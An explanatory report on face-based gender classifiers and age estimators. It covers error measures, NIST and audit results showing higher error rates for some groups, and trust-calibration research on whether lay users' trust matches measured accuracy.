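# Does lay users' trust in AI gender and age classifiers track their measured accuracy?

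## What do gender and age classifiers do, and who relies on them?

Gender classifiers and age estimators are programs that return a guess about a person's gender or age from an image of their face. A gender classifier returns a label, usually "man" or "woman". An age estimator returns an age in years, or a pass or fail against an age limit. Shops use age estimators when they sell alcohol, and websites and online games use them to separate children from adults. Both kinds of program differ from face recognition, which establishes who somebody is by comparing two images to see whether they show the same person. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that age estimation needs only one image. The operator can delete that image once the software has produced a number. Their report comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),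 which runs the best-known public tests of this software.

Most people who use or are affected by these classifiers' guesses have no training in AI. They seldom find out whether a particular guess was right, so they have to decide on other grounds how far to trust it.

### From a face to a label or an age

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides an age check into four stages. A face detector finds the head in the frame. A liveness check then tests whether the camera is facing a living person rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. Next, a model estimates the person's age from the image, and the operator's rule turns that estimate into a decision.

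Developers train the estimation model on very large numbers of photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting it until its estimates come close to the recorded ages. Given a new photograph, the software converts the face into a set of numbers and applies the patterns from training, according to *Facial age estimation* (2026), a public guide from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Engineers once chose the relevant features by hand, such as wrinkle density and skin texture. Deep neural networks extract their own features through many layers of calculation, and Guest, Lievens and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Age Estimation*, credit them with a large gain in accuracy. It is hard to tell why a network returned 26 and not 19, so even specialists judge such systems mainly by their test results.

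The estimates are also noisy. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran six algorithms on a 60-second video of one of their report's authors, the estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

A gender classifier works similarly, but developers train it on faces with gender labels, and it returns one of those labels, often with a confidence score, which is the model's own calculation of how strongly the image favours that label. One example is Rekognition, a face analysis service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which also estimates age as a range with a lowest and a highest value, according to AWS's *FaceDetail* page for developers. AWS warns customers that the gender label depends on physical appearance, so a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labelled female. It tells them not to use the label to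 determine anyone's gender identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. It recommends the tool for statistics about large groups of unnamed users.

A confidence score of 95 per cent on one image does not guarantee that 95 out of 100 labels with that score are right, though it is easy to read it that way. Only a test against recorded labels can establish how many are right. Operators can still use the score to decide which predictions to check, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe a setting that sends those below a chosen confidence to human reviewers. Because these reviewers see mostly doubtful cases, they will probably form a lower opinion of the software than a test on all the images would support.

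To turn an estimated age into a pass or fail, a system only has to compare it with a threshold. Some developers offer a separate yes-or-no function, but Hanaoka and colleagues found that these functions did no better than estimating the age and comparing. Because estimates can be wrong, operators usually set the threshold above the legal limit, at what is called the challenge age. For a limit of 18, a challenge age of 25 is common. Anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more passes, and everyone else must show other proof, such as an identity document.

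### Measuring the errors

The basic measure of a gender classifier's accuracy is its error rate, the share of images on which its label differs from the recorded gender. A classifier that gets 30 of 1,000 images wrong has an error rate of 3 per cent.

Almost every age estimate is wrong by some amount, so testers ask how wrong. The mean absolute error is the average distance in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction:

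MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|, where N is the number of images.

Two further measures matter when the software enforces an age limit. The false positive rate is the share of people under the limit whom the system accepts as old enough. The false negative rate is the share of people at or over the limit whose estimated ages fall below the threshold, so they must prove their age. An invented example with five customers, a legal limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25 shows how the measures differ.

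| True age | Estimated age | Distance (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 | 3 | must show proof |
| 17 | 26 | 9 | passes |
| 20 | 23 | 3 | must show proof |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | passes |
| 45 | 42 | 3 | passes |

The differences between estimated and actual age add up to 20 years across the five customers, so the mean absolute error is 4 years. Of the two customers under 18, the 17-year-old passes, so the false positive rate is one in two. Of the three adults, the 20-year-old has to show proof, so the false negative rate is one in three. If the shop lowered the threshold to 18, everyone would pass. The false positive rate would rise to 100 per cent and the false negative rate would fall to zero, but the mean absolute error would stay at 4 years.

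Now suppose the software had estimated the 17-year-old's age as 8 instead of 26. The error would still be nine years and the mean absolute error would still be 4, but no minor would have passed. Hanaoka and colleagues consider the mean absolute error unsuitable for judging checks against an age limit because it does not show how many of the errors are large overestimates.

The consequences of an age classifier's errors depend on the setting. In a shop, a false positive (a child classified as an adult) lets the child buy alcohol. At a border, where the person may be an asylum seeker without papers, the same error could help to place a child among adults. A false negative (an adult classified as a child) delays a shopper by a minute, but at a border it could put an adult in a school or a children's home.

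The number of errors also depends on who tries to pass the check, so two shops with identical devices can see quite different numbers of mistakes. A 17-year-old is much more likely than a 14-year-old to pass for 25, and probably more likely to try. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore propose a weighted false positive rate, which weights each age by its share of the population and the chance that someone of that age would try to get through. For illustration, they assume that 60 per cent of 17-year-olds would try, compared with about 1 per cent of 13-year-olds. They call this model ad hoc and leave local analysts to replace it.

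### Three positions of a lay user

An advised user receives a classifier's output and makes their own decision, as when a shop assistant sees an age estimate and then decides whether to sell. *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices* (McConvey, 2026) reported in August that police in Cumbria and Lancashire were supplying such devices to businesses that had failed test purchases, in which the police check whether staff will sell to someone under age. The device shows a red or a green light, and staff can still ask for identification. Asian Trader's *Cumbria and Lancashire police turn to MyCheckr to tackle underage sales* quotes a police sergeant who believes that it "removes human error" and a manager at the manufacturer who calls it "highly accurate". Neither gives an error rate, so a shop assistant who heard only these claims would have a reason to trust the device but no figure for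 judging how much to trust it.

British immigration officers may soon be in the same position, with more at stake. The Home Office is testing age estimation throughout 2026 and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027. Officers who doubt an asylum seeker's stated age would use the estimate as one piece of information and still make the decision themselves.

The software also has an audience of people who never handle its output but read or hear how good it is. In June 2026 Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, was telling users and parents that its age check had a mean absolute error "within 1.4 years" for under-18s, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. This figure is an average, and individual estimates can miss by far more, but a parent could easily read it as the maximum error. It also leaves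 out how often a child is placed in the wrong age group, which a worried parent would want to know. Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* lists six groups (under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20 and 21 or over) that determine whom a user can chat with, and a small overestimate is enough to put a 15-year-old in the next group up. Readers of the trade press get a different measure. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest false positive rate in one round of NIST's results, at a challenge age of 25, was 0.017, or fewer than two in a hundred. Nobody can convert one measure into the other without the underlying data.

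The classified person is the one whose face the software analyses. Roblox confirmed to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that since January 2026 every user worldwide has had to complete a facial age check before using chat. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* relayed reports from the first week of children classed as adults, adults classed as children, and a child who got past the check with a drawn-on moustache and stubble. heise online's *Roblox asks users for age verification* mentions a 23-year-old whom the software reportedly put at 16 or 17. Such reports show that mistakes happen, but not how often. To correct errors, Roblox lets users estimated to be 18 or over redo the check once, parents with a linked account correct a child's age once, and users with government identification prove their age.

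The classified person has an advantage over the shop assistant because they normally know their own age and can see at once whether the estimate is close. But people who have just been put in the wrong age group may well judge the whole system by that single case. A person can also hold more than one position, as when a parent reads Roblox's accuracy figure (audience) and then decides whether to correct a child's estimated age (advised user).

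An error rate for a gender classifier means little unless the tester specifies which record of gender counts as correct, and people can dispute that choice. Giggle for Girls was an Australian women-only app that used software to check that new users' selfies showed a woman's face. In 2021 the software admitted Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, but a person who reviewed the decision then restricted her access. Tickle sued, and in May the Federal Court of Australia held on appeal, in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), that the company had directly discriminated against her by excluding her because of her gender-related appearance in the selfie. *Female-only app Giggle For Girls loses appeal in trans discrimination case* (Maskell, 2026) reports that Australia's High Court blocked a further appeal in September. *Not a giggling matter*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, notes that the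 official register of births records Tickle as female. Measured against that register, the software's label was correct and the reviewer's decision was a mistake. An operator who wanted to admit only people registered female at birth would count the same label as an error.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Much research on how people deal with fallible machines predates this software. *Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. The shop assistant is uncertain of the customer's age, and vulnerable because an illegal sale can bring a fine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine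 shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers. None of this evidence concerns face software, but the terms are easy to apply to it. For example, a shop assistant misuses an age classifier by selling to a customer in school uniform because the device shows a green light.

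Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which become frequent when designers ignore how rare the thing they want to detect is. Age checks are prone to this problem because most people who buy alcohol are adults, and a challenge age of 25 deliberately sends young adults to a further check. Many red lights, perhaps most in some shops, will therefore be for customers who are old enough. Staff who notice this may stop paying attention to the red light, even when the device works as its makers intended.

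Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See list other influences, including workload, a person's confidence in their own ability, shortage of time, and the effort of using the machine. An assistant with a long queue may follow the green light despite doubting it, while a doorman with twenty years' experience may trust the device but still use his own judgment.

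Rules can make people use a classifier whether or not they trust it. One off-licence in Preston must now use an age-check device, alongside proof of age, for every alcohol sale to keep its licence, and Roblox players must face a camera age check before they can chat. At the border, rules may instead stop officers from acting on an estimate they trust. An officer could fully believe an estimate of 19 and still treat the person as a child, because under current Home Office policy, someone without documents is treated as an adult at this first stage only if two officers independently judge that they look and behave significantly over 18.

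A questionnaire about trust and a count of how often people follow an estimate measure different things, so their results can differ even when both are correct. Lee and See warn that researchers who treat trust as a behaviour risk confusing its effects with those of workload or self-confidence.

It is still unsettled whether lay users' trust rises and falls with a classifier's measured accuracy. Lee and See divide the fit between trust and ability into calibration, resolution and specificity, which usually describe trust in a machine or one of its functions. But a face classifier's accuracy can also vary with the sex or regional origin of the person being classified. Trust that suits the device's performance on one customer may be too high for the next, so the question must cover whether trust follows accuracy for each group of classified people as well as overall.

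## What would it mean for trust to match accuracy?

Comparing trust, which is an attitude, with accuracy, which is a test result, requires a rule. The usual rule comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, which drew on research into industrial plants, aircraft, ships and cars. The review's evidence comes mostly from people supervising machines, so applying the rule to software that classifies faces means reasoning by analogy.

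### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See explain calibration and resolution with a diagram. The horizontal axis is the automation's capability, which they also call its trustworthiness, and the vertical axis is how much a person trusts it. A diagonal line shows where trust equals capability. The area above the line is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. A shop assistant who strongly trusts an inaccurate age estimator would be at the upper left, and one who distrusts an accurate estimator would be at the lower right.

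Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See credit the idea to Muir's work in 1987 and Lee and Moray's in 1994. They take the idea of resolution from a 1998 paper by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, and define it as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, trust hardly changes even if the automation becomes much better or much worse.

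Specificity, which the diagram does not show, is the degree to which trust attaches to one part of a system (functional specificity) or follows changes over time and between situations (temporal specificity).

The review contains no formulas for these properties, but simple ones are easy to supply. Let T be a user's trust and C the system's capability, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

Calibration gap = T − C

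Resolution = change in T ÷ change in C

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is distrust. A resolution of 1 means that trust rises by one point for every point of capability, and a resolution of 0 means that the user trusts good and bad systems equally. Measuring specificity requires more than one value of T. For example, some programs return both a gender label and an age. A user with low functional specificity trusts the whole program to the same degree, while one with high functional specificity has separate levels of trust for the label and the age, each of which may or may not match the program's C for that task.

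### Three users and three age estimators

Suppose three devices sort customers into "under 25" and "25 or over". In a test on the same faces, device A gets 60 per cent right, device B 75 per cent and device C 90 per cent. Three shop assistants who have used all the devices say what percentage they expect each device to get right. For now, their answers can serve as a measure of their trust.

| User | Device A (60%) | Device B (75%) | Device C (90%) | Average gap | Resolution |
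|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 70 | 85 | 100 | +10 | 1 |
| Carla | 50 | 75 | 100 | 0 | 1.67 |

Anna's trust matches the devices' accuracy on average, but she overtrusts device A by 15 points and undertrusts device C by 15, and would have no reason to prefer either if her manager asked which to buy. Ben would pick the right device, but he would also expect it never to make a mistake, and might stop looking at customers' faces himself. The average size of their errors, regardless of direction, doesn't distinguish them, since it is 10 points for both.

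They need different help, though. Someone could correct Ben's trust by telling him that all three devices are a little worse than he thinks, but Anna would have to learn about each device separately.

Carla's trust moves in the right direction but too far, so higher resolution is not always better. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers on matching trust to a system's capabilities, reports that Merritt and colleagues raised this concern about their own measure of "trust sensitivity". People whose trust changes dramatically with reliability may overreact and then rely on the system too much or too little.

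Anna's answer for device B is exactly right, but only by luck, because she would have said 75 whatever the device did. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard researchers use that excludes such cases, under which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Comparing one user's trust with one device's accuracy can't establish that causal link. An experimenter has to change the system's accuracy, or compare systems, and see whether trust changes too.

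Results from other tasks suggest that many people fall somewhere between Anna and Ben. In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues report that users generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. In some experiments, however, participants overtrusted poor systems and undertrusted good ones. A resolution between 0 and 1 produces this pattern when a user's line crosses the diagonal somewhere in the middle. The surveyed tasks include baggage screening, driving and identifying plants, but not guessing age or gender from faces. Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies.

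### Separate trust for each function and situation

Evidence from other machines is divided on whether an obvious mistake about a customer's gender would make people doubt the same program's age estimates. Lee and See cite experiments on simulated plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Wischnewski and colleagues describe two later papers in which distrust did spread. In one, a single inaccurate system led people to check similar but independent systems more often and trust them less. In the other, the failure of one subsystem lowered trust in the whole system. Lee and See think that exactly how closely operators' trust is tied to individual parts of a system depends on what information they receive and what they are trying to do.

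If a shop's camera works badly after dark, a shop assistant whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust it less in the evening and more again the next morning. An assistant whose trust has low temporal specificity would form a single opinion of the camera over several months. The review leaves open whether a "situation" could include the demographic group of the person in front of the camera.

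Trust also takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation could describe how operators' trust changed after faults, and that the resulting time-series model accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in their reliance. The simplest equation of this type is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where τ, the time constant, sets how slowly trust catches up with capability. Imagine that a device's accuracy suddenly drops from 90 to 60 per cent, that the assistant's trust started at 90, and that τ is 20 customers. After 20 customers trust has fallen to about 71, and after 40 to about 64. The assistant gets close to the right level eventually, but overtrusts the device for every customer in between.

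Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust usually falls more steeply when reliability drops than it rises when reliability improves, whereas the equation treats the two changes alike. In one experiment, people who had watched a system decline from perfect to 80 per cent reliability thought it less reliable than did people who had seen 80 per cent throughout. The equation also assumes that users see evidence of C. Operators of a simulated plant had such evidence because they could see what their pumps were doing, but a shop assistant using an age classifier seldom learns a customer's true age.

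### Performance, process and purpose

People usually trust a system to some extent even when they have no evidence of its accuracy. Lee and See explain this with three bases of trust, which Lee and Moray identified in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of success and failure. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. The three roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, qualities that make people trust each other.

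When an age-check device first arrives in a shop, the staff have no record of its performance and probably can't follow its process. They do know its purpose, because somebody has told them that it helps to stop sales to children. According to Lee and See, early trust can rest on purpose alone. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of that kind of trust. But trust with only one basis can be volatile, and staff who trust a device for its good purpose may quickly stop trusting it after an embarrassing mistake.

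A person may have reasons to trust or distrust a classifier that no accuracy test could change, such as a belief that software should not assign genders to strangers at all. If that person gives an accurate gender classifier a low trust rating, the rating does not mean they underestimated its accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues acknowledge this limit to their survey, which compares trust only with capability. They cite an experiment in which people rated systems that made ethical decisions as more capable but less moral.

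It helps to ask about the three bases of trust separately. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust on separate scales for each basis. Changes in how well the plant worked explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the others. Many trust questionnaires contain separate questions for the different bases, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse the answers separately. An overall score that combines all three bases will probably follow accuracy less closely than a score for performance alone.

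### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is a questionnaire in which people rate statements about the system. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 16 studies that used the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Other studies asked a single question, which interrupts the task less but gives less reliable answers. Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, but the answers are hard to compare with accuracy.

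Whether a user's trust matches a device's accuracy can depend on how the trust rating is converted to a percentage. Suppose a device gets 80 per cent of its two-way decisions right, and a user rates their trust in it as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71 per cent, so the user seems to trust the device 9 points too little. But the scale starts at 1, so perhaps 1 should count as 0 per cent and 7 as 100. A rating of 5 then becomes 67 per cent, which is 13 points too low. It is just as reasonable to count 1 as 50 per cent, because a coin toss would get about half of two-way decisions right. On that conversion, 5 becomes 83 per cent, and the same user trusts the device slightly too much.

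We can't tell from the user's answer which conversion is right. The step from 4 to 5 may not mean as much as the step from 6 to 7, and two people may mean different things by 5. Capability is also hard to reduce to one number, since an age estimator has both a mean absolute error in years and a false positive rate, and neither fully describes its capability. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability lie on different latent scales, meaning that researchers can only infer both from indirect signs, and that a direct comparison is impossible.

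Most of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed avoid the problem by comparing groups. If people who used a highly reliable system rate their trust higher than people who used an unreliable one, the researchers call that trust calibrated. This is a weak test of resolution. If the ratings were 5.8 for a system with 90 per cent reliability and 5.2 for one with 60 per cent, they would be in the right order, but both groups might still overtrust their systems. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against such relative measures.

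They prefer correlations between trust and capability, but a correlation shows only how consistently trust follows capability, not how far trust moves or whether it is too high. Ben's answers have a correlation of 1 with the devices' accuracy, despite his constant overtrust. The answers of a user who said 74, 75 and 76 would also have a correlation of 1, although that user's resolution would be only one fifteenth.

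Asking users to estimate accuracy puts their answers in the same units as measured accuracy. If someone expects a device to be right 85 times in 100 and it is right 75 times, the gap is 10 percentage points. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) uses this approach with an automated decision aid, and assesses both how sensitive people's estimates are to reliability and how well calibrated they are. However, an estimate is a belief, which on Lee and See's account influences trust but is not the same thing. A shop assistant could believe that a device is right 95 per cent of the time and still not trust it when the shop's licence is at stake. Estimates are still useful because, as *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) argues, people can base their trust on adequate expectations only if they have assessed the system accurately.

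Some researchers instead ask users whether their own trust fits the system. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses such self-assessments because it did not measure how well the systems performed, and it acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of performance. Anna, who is right on average but wrong about two devices out of three, might sincerely report that her trust was about right. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that assessing the balance between trust and capability offers more insight than measuring it objectively. One of its examples of poor calibration is a person who distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law. But calling that distrust a mistake requires evidence that the car drives safely, so the example seems to depend on the kind of evidence that the argument plays down.

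### Agreement, switching and the right amount of reliance

Many researchers count how often people's decisions agree with the system's output, as in the main experiment on guessing ages. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, researchers have used this count as evidence of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts.

Agreement between a user and a classifier is easy to record, but it doesn't by itself show that the user relied on the classifier. Suppose a shop assistant and a device each sort 100 customers into "under 25" and "25 or over", and 80 of the customers are so obviously young or old that both would always give the same answer. An assistant who never looked at the device would still agree with it on those 80 and, by chance, on perhaps half of the other 20, for an agreement rate of about 90 per cent.

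A better design asks users for their own answer first, shows them the output, and counts how often they switch to it when the two differ. For ages in years, a researcher can calculate how far the user moved:

Share of the distance moved = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (software's estimate − first answer)

A user who guesses 20, sees an estimate of 26 and settles on 23 has moved halfway to the estimate. This design excludes agreement that would have occurred anyway, but it changes the task, because shop assistants don't normally guess an age before they look at the device's light. Moving towards the estimate also reflects more than trust, since someone who thinks they are bad at guessing ages may adopt the estimate of a device they hardly trust.

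How often a user should switch to the device's answer depends on how often the device is right when the two disagree, which can be lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose the device is right 90 per cent of the time, the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 26 customers in every 100. The device will be right in 18 of those cases and the assistant in 8, so the device is right in about 69 per cent of disagreements.

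An assistant who can't tell the 18 cases from the 8 does best by switching every time, which makes them right in 69 per cent of the disagreements. Switching in a random 69 per cent of them, to match the device's success rate, would lower that to about 57 per cent. Total reliance on an imperfect device can therefore be sensible. Lee and See similarly accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though it leads to some wrong outcomes. In a real shop the two mistakes have different consequences, so an assistant might reasonably switch only when the device suggests asking for proof of age. The diagonal in the diagram relates trust to capability and doesn't set a target for the percentage of outputs a person should accept.

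Researchers who want to use behaviour to measure calibration must therefore first work out what the best behaviour is. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that took roughly this approach. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles and could either check each image by hand or leave it to an automated aid. Because participants earned credit for both speed and accuracy, the researchers could define an ideal number of images to delegate. In one example, delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as distrust. Even so, a participant might have delegated more images just to save effort. Wischnewski and colleagues recommend combining behaviour with tested questionnaires, which at least lets researchers notice when the two disagree.

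### From calibration to responsivity

John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review, later helped to revise its approach. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research has concentrated on calibrating people's trust and neglected how people and increasingly capable machines affect each other. They examine the situation in which someone decides, the signs people and machines use to convey meaning, the sequence of their interactions, and their strategies. They think designers should support a continuing process of trusting, by building systems with what they call responsivity, rather than aim to maximise trust or even to calibrate it.

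His co-author, Erin Chiou, has since tried to make that idea measurable with Jessica Lee. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, they define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Their team listed 15 issues that could affect an operator's trust and grouped them under five draft criteria: ability, human-centredness, collaboration, contextualisation and prioritisation.

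An age-check device would have to do a lot to meet these criteria. Ability includes telling the user in good time when the device lacks something it needs, so it might report that a customer's face was in shadow instead of showing a light. Human-centredness could mean detecting that the shop assistant had missed a red light. Prioritisation means putting shared goals first, so the shop's duty not to sell alcohol to children would outweigh the assistant's wish to shorten the queue.

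Chiou and Jessica Lee knew of no instrument for assessing responsivity when they wrote. In September 2025, Lee, Chiou and colleagues presented work on such an instrument in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, as part of a project on responsivity. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) is sympathetic to the relational approach but adds that making systems more responsive will require studying human values, social norms and conflicts.

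Much of the older framework survives this criticism. Chiou and Jessica Lee still want people to have the right information at the right time, and they are mainly concerned with people and machines that work together for long periods on loosely defined tasks. A shop assistant who glances at a red or green light has a much simpler relationship with the software, close to the supervision that Lee and See had in mind. Whether users trust the software more than its test results justify also remains a factual question, whatever designers should aim for. A more responsive device could even make excess trust more likely, if its helpful behaviour increased users' trust without its estimates getting better.

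The relational approach is more useful to the person being classified. If the software puts a Roblox player in the wrong age group, the player may care less about the software's average error than about whether the company will let them correct the mistake, which neither T nor C measures.

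## How accurate are the classifiers, and for whom?

Accuracy tests directly measure how well gender classifiers and age estimators perform, but they involve no users and so don't measure trust. With good photographs, the best gender classifiers get nearly every face right, and the best age estimators are off by two or three years on average. But error rates are many times higher for some groups of people than for others.

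### Gender errors fall mostly on women

*Gender Shades*, an audit Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018, drew attention to unequal errors in gender classification. Owens, Freiburger and colleagues call it foundational in *Face the Facts*. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the great majority of faces in two existing sets of test photographs were light-skinned. With a dermatologist's help, they assembled a new set balanced by skin tone and ran it through three commercial classifiers, which misclassified darker-skinned women disproportionately often.

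The mix of faces in a test matters because an overall error rate is a weighted average:

Overall error rate = Σ (group's share of the images × group's error rate)

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of everyone else. If that group supplies 5 per cent of the test images, the overall error rate is about 2.5 per cent, which looks good. If it supplies half, the same classifier's overall error rate is 15.5 per cent.

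Owens and colleagues carried out a similar audit between December 2022 and May 2023. They selected 1,492 photographs from seven databases that psychologists use. The people pictured all had neutral expressions and had stated their own gender and race. Amazon's Rekognition labelled 98.4 per cent of the faces correctly, Kairos 96.3 per cent, Face++ 93.2 per cent and Deepface 72.5 per cent.

Those totals don't show who the errors affected. Face++ labelled every man correctly but labelled about 100 women as men, so its accuracy on women was about 88 per cent. Deepface also mislabelled women significantly more often than men. It labelled only 20 per cent of Black women correctly, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

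For Kairos and Rekognition, accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between women and men overall. Among women, however, accuracy differed by race in all four systems, and Black women had the highest error rate in each. Among men, it did not differ significantly by race in any system. Kairos mislabelled 16 of 180 Black women (9 per cent) and 6 of 151 Black men (4 per cent). Black women made up 12 per cent of the faces in the test but 29 per cent of Kairos's errors.

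Rekognition made only about 24 errors across ten combinations of gender and race, so a few different results would have noticeably changed its group error rates. The evidence is also more than three years old, and developers may have updated their software since. The test photographs were clear and posed, so error rates would probably be higher with an ordinary shop camera.

Owens and colleagues blended the faces in each group into an average face to see which features went with the errors. The average face of the Black women whom Kairos labelled correctly had lighter skin than that of the Black women it labelled as men. Face shape and facial hair seemed to matter too. The researchers compared the averages by eye, so these features are only possible causes of the errors.

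### Which record of gender is correct?

Researchers testing gender classifiers have taken the correct label from different sources. Buolamwini and Gebru used gender as perceived by other people, while Owens and colleagues used self-identified gender so that any harm they found would be harm to the group they were measuring. The label could also come from an official register. These sources agree for most people but can differ for a transgender person, as the dispute over the Giggle app illustrates.

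Testing a classifier against labels from onlookers probably makes it seem more accurate than it is, because the onlookers and the software both rely on appearance. If both label a woman with short hair and a square jaw as a man, the test counts the software's answer as correct, though it would be an error if the test used the gender she reports.

If people's own identity is the standard, a classifier that can answer only "man" or "woman" has an error rate of 100 per cent for non-binary people, however well it performs on everyone else. Suppose a test includes 990 women and men, 20 of whom the classifier mislabels, and 10 non-binary people. The overall error rate is 2 per cent if the tester leaves out the non-binary people and 3 per cent if the tester includes them.

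Most tests of gender classifiers leave out non-binary people. Owens and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Os Keyes, which found that research on automatic gender recognition treated gender as binary 95 per cent of the time. They acknowledge as a limitation that the databases they used also had only binary labels. More training data can't solve this problem, because a third label would help only if non-binary people had a recognisable look, and there is no reason to expect that. Keyes argues that a "trans-inclusive system for non-consensually defining someone's gender is a contradiction". On that view, a lower error rate would not make the software acceptable.

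Age is easier to check, because a date of birth doesn't depend on anyone's perception. But testers can measure accuracy only on people whose dates of birth they know, and an asylum seeker without papers may have no reliable record to compare with the estimate.

### NIST's test of age estimators

NIST's ongoing test is the largest public source of error rates for age estimation. Developers anywhere can enter a program for free, up to once every four months, according to NIST. Many entries are prototypes, so a shop's device may use a different version or a different program.

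Hanaoka and colleagues used about eleven million images from four official collections: photographs from US immigration offices, visa photographs from consulates in Mexico, webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States, and police mugshots. In NIST's 2014 test, the best program had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on visa photographs. By 2024, the lowest error on the same collection was 3.1 years.

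Age estimation has improved unevenly since 2014. The August 2025 edition of the report covers 33 programs, nine of which had larger average errors than the best program of 2014. The largest reduction in average error was about 1.7 years. Even so, no program came closer to the true age than the 2014 program on more than 67 per cent of the photographs.

The mean absolute errors below are in years, come from that edition, and are for immigration-office photographs. The four programs differ in how their accuracy changes with age.

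| Program | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 31–50 | Men 31–50 | Women 51–80 | Men 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| yoti-003 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| innovatrics-001 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| youverse-000 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 9.7 |

Of the 33 programs, 28 had a larger average error for women aged 18 to 30 than for men of the same age. Errors also tend to grow with age. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute this to differences in how fast people visibly age, and suspect that some developers concentrate on young faces because their customers do. Errors are smaller for children. The most accurate program in 2024 was off by about four months on average for babies under one, compared with three and a half years for thirty-year-olds.

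Large errors on older faces matter little when a shop uses the software to check whether customers are old enough to buy alcohol, because a 70-year-old woman judged to be 58 still passes. The same errors would matter a great deal to a company counting its older customers.

### Small gaps in years become large gaps at the threshold

Large overestimates that let minors past a challenge age of 25 can be much more common in one group than another, even when the groups' average errors are similar. Suppose a program's estimates for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, centred on 18 for group A and 20 for group B. The mean absolute error is about 2.5 years for A and 3.5 for B, but 1 per cent of group A are estimated to be 25 or older, compared with nearly 5 per cent of group B.

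NIST found similar gaps and much larger ones. The next table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds whom each of four programs estimated to be at least 25, again from immigration-office photographs.

| Program | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Europe | Girls, East Asia | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Europe | Boys, East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
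| innovatrics-001 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| dermalog-002 | 14 | 31 | 29 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| neurotechnology-001 | 9 | 14 | 26 | 10 | 6 | 37 |

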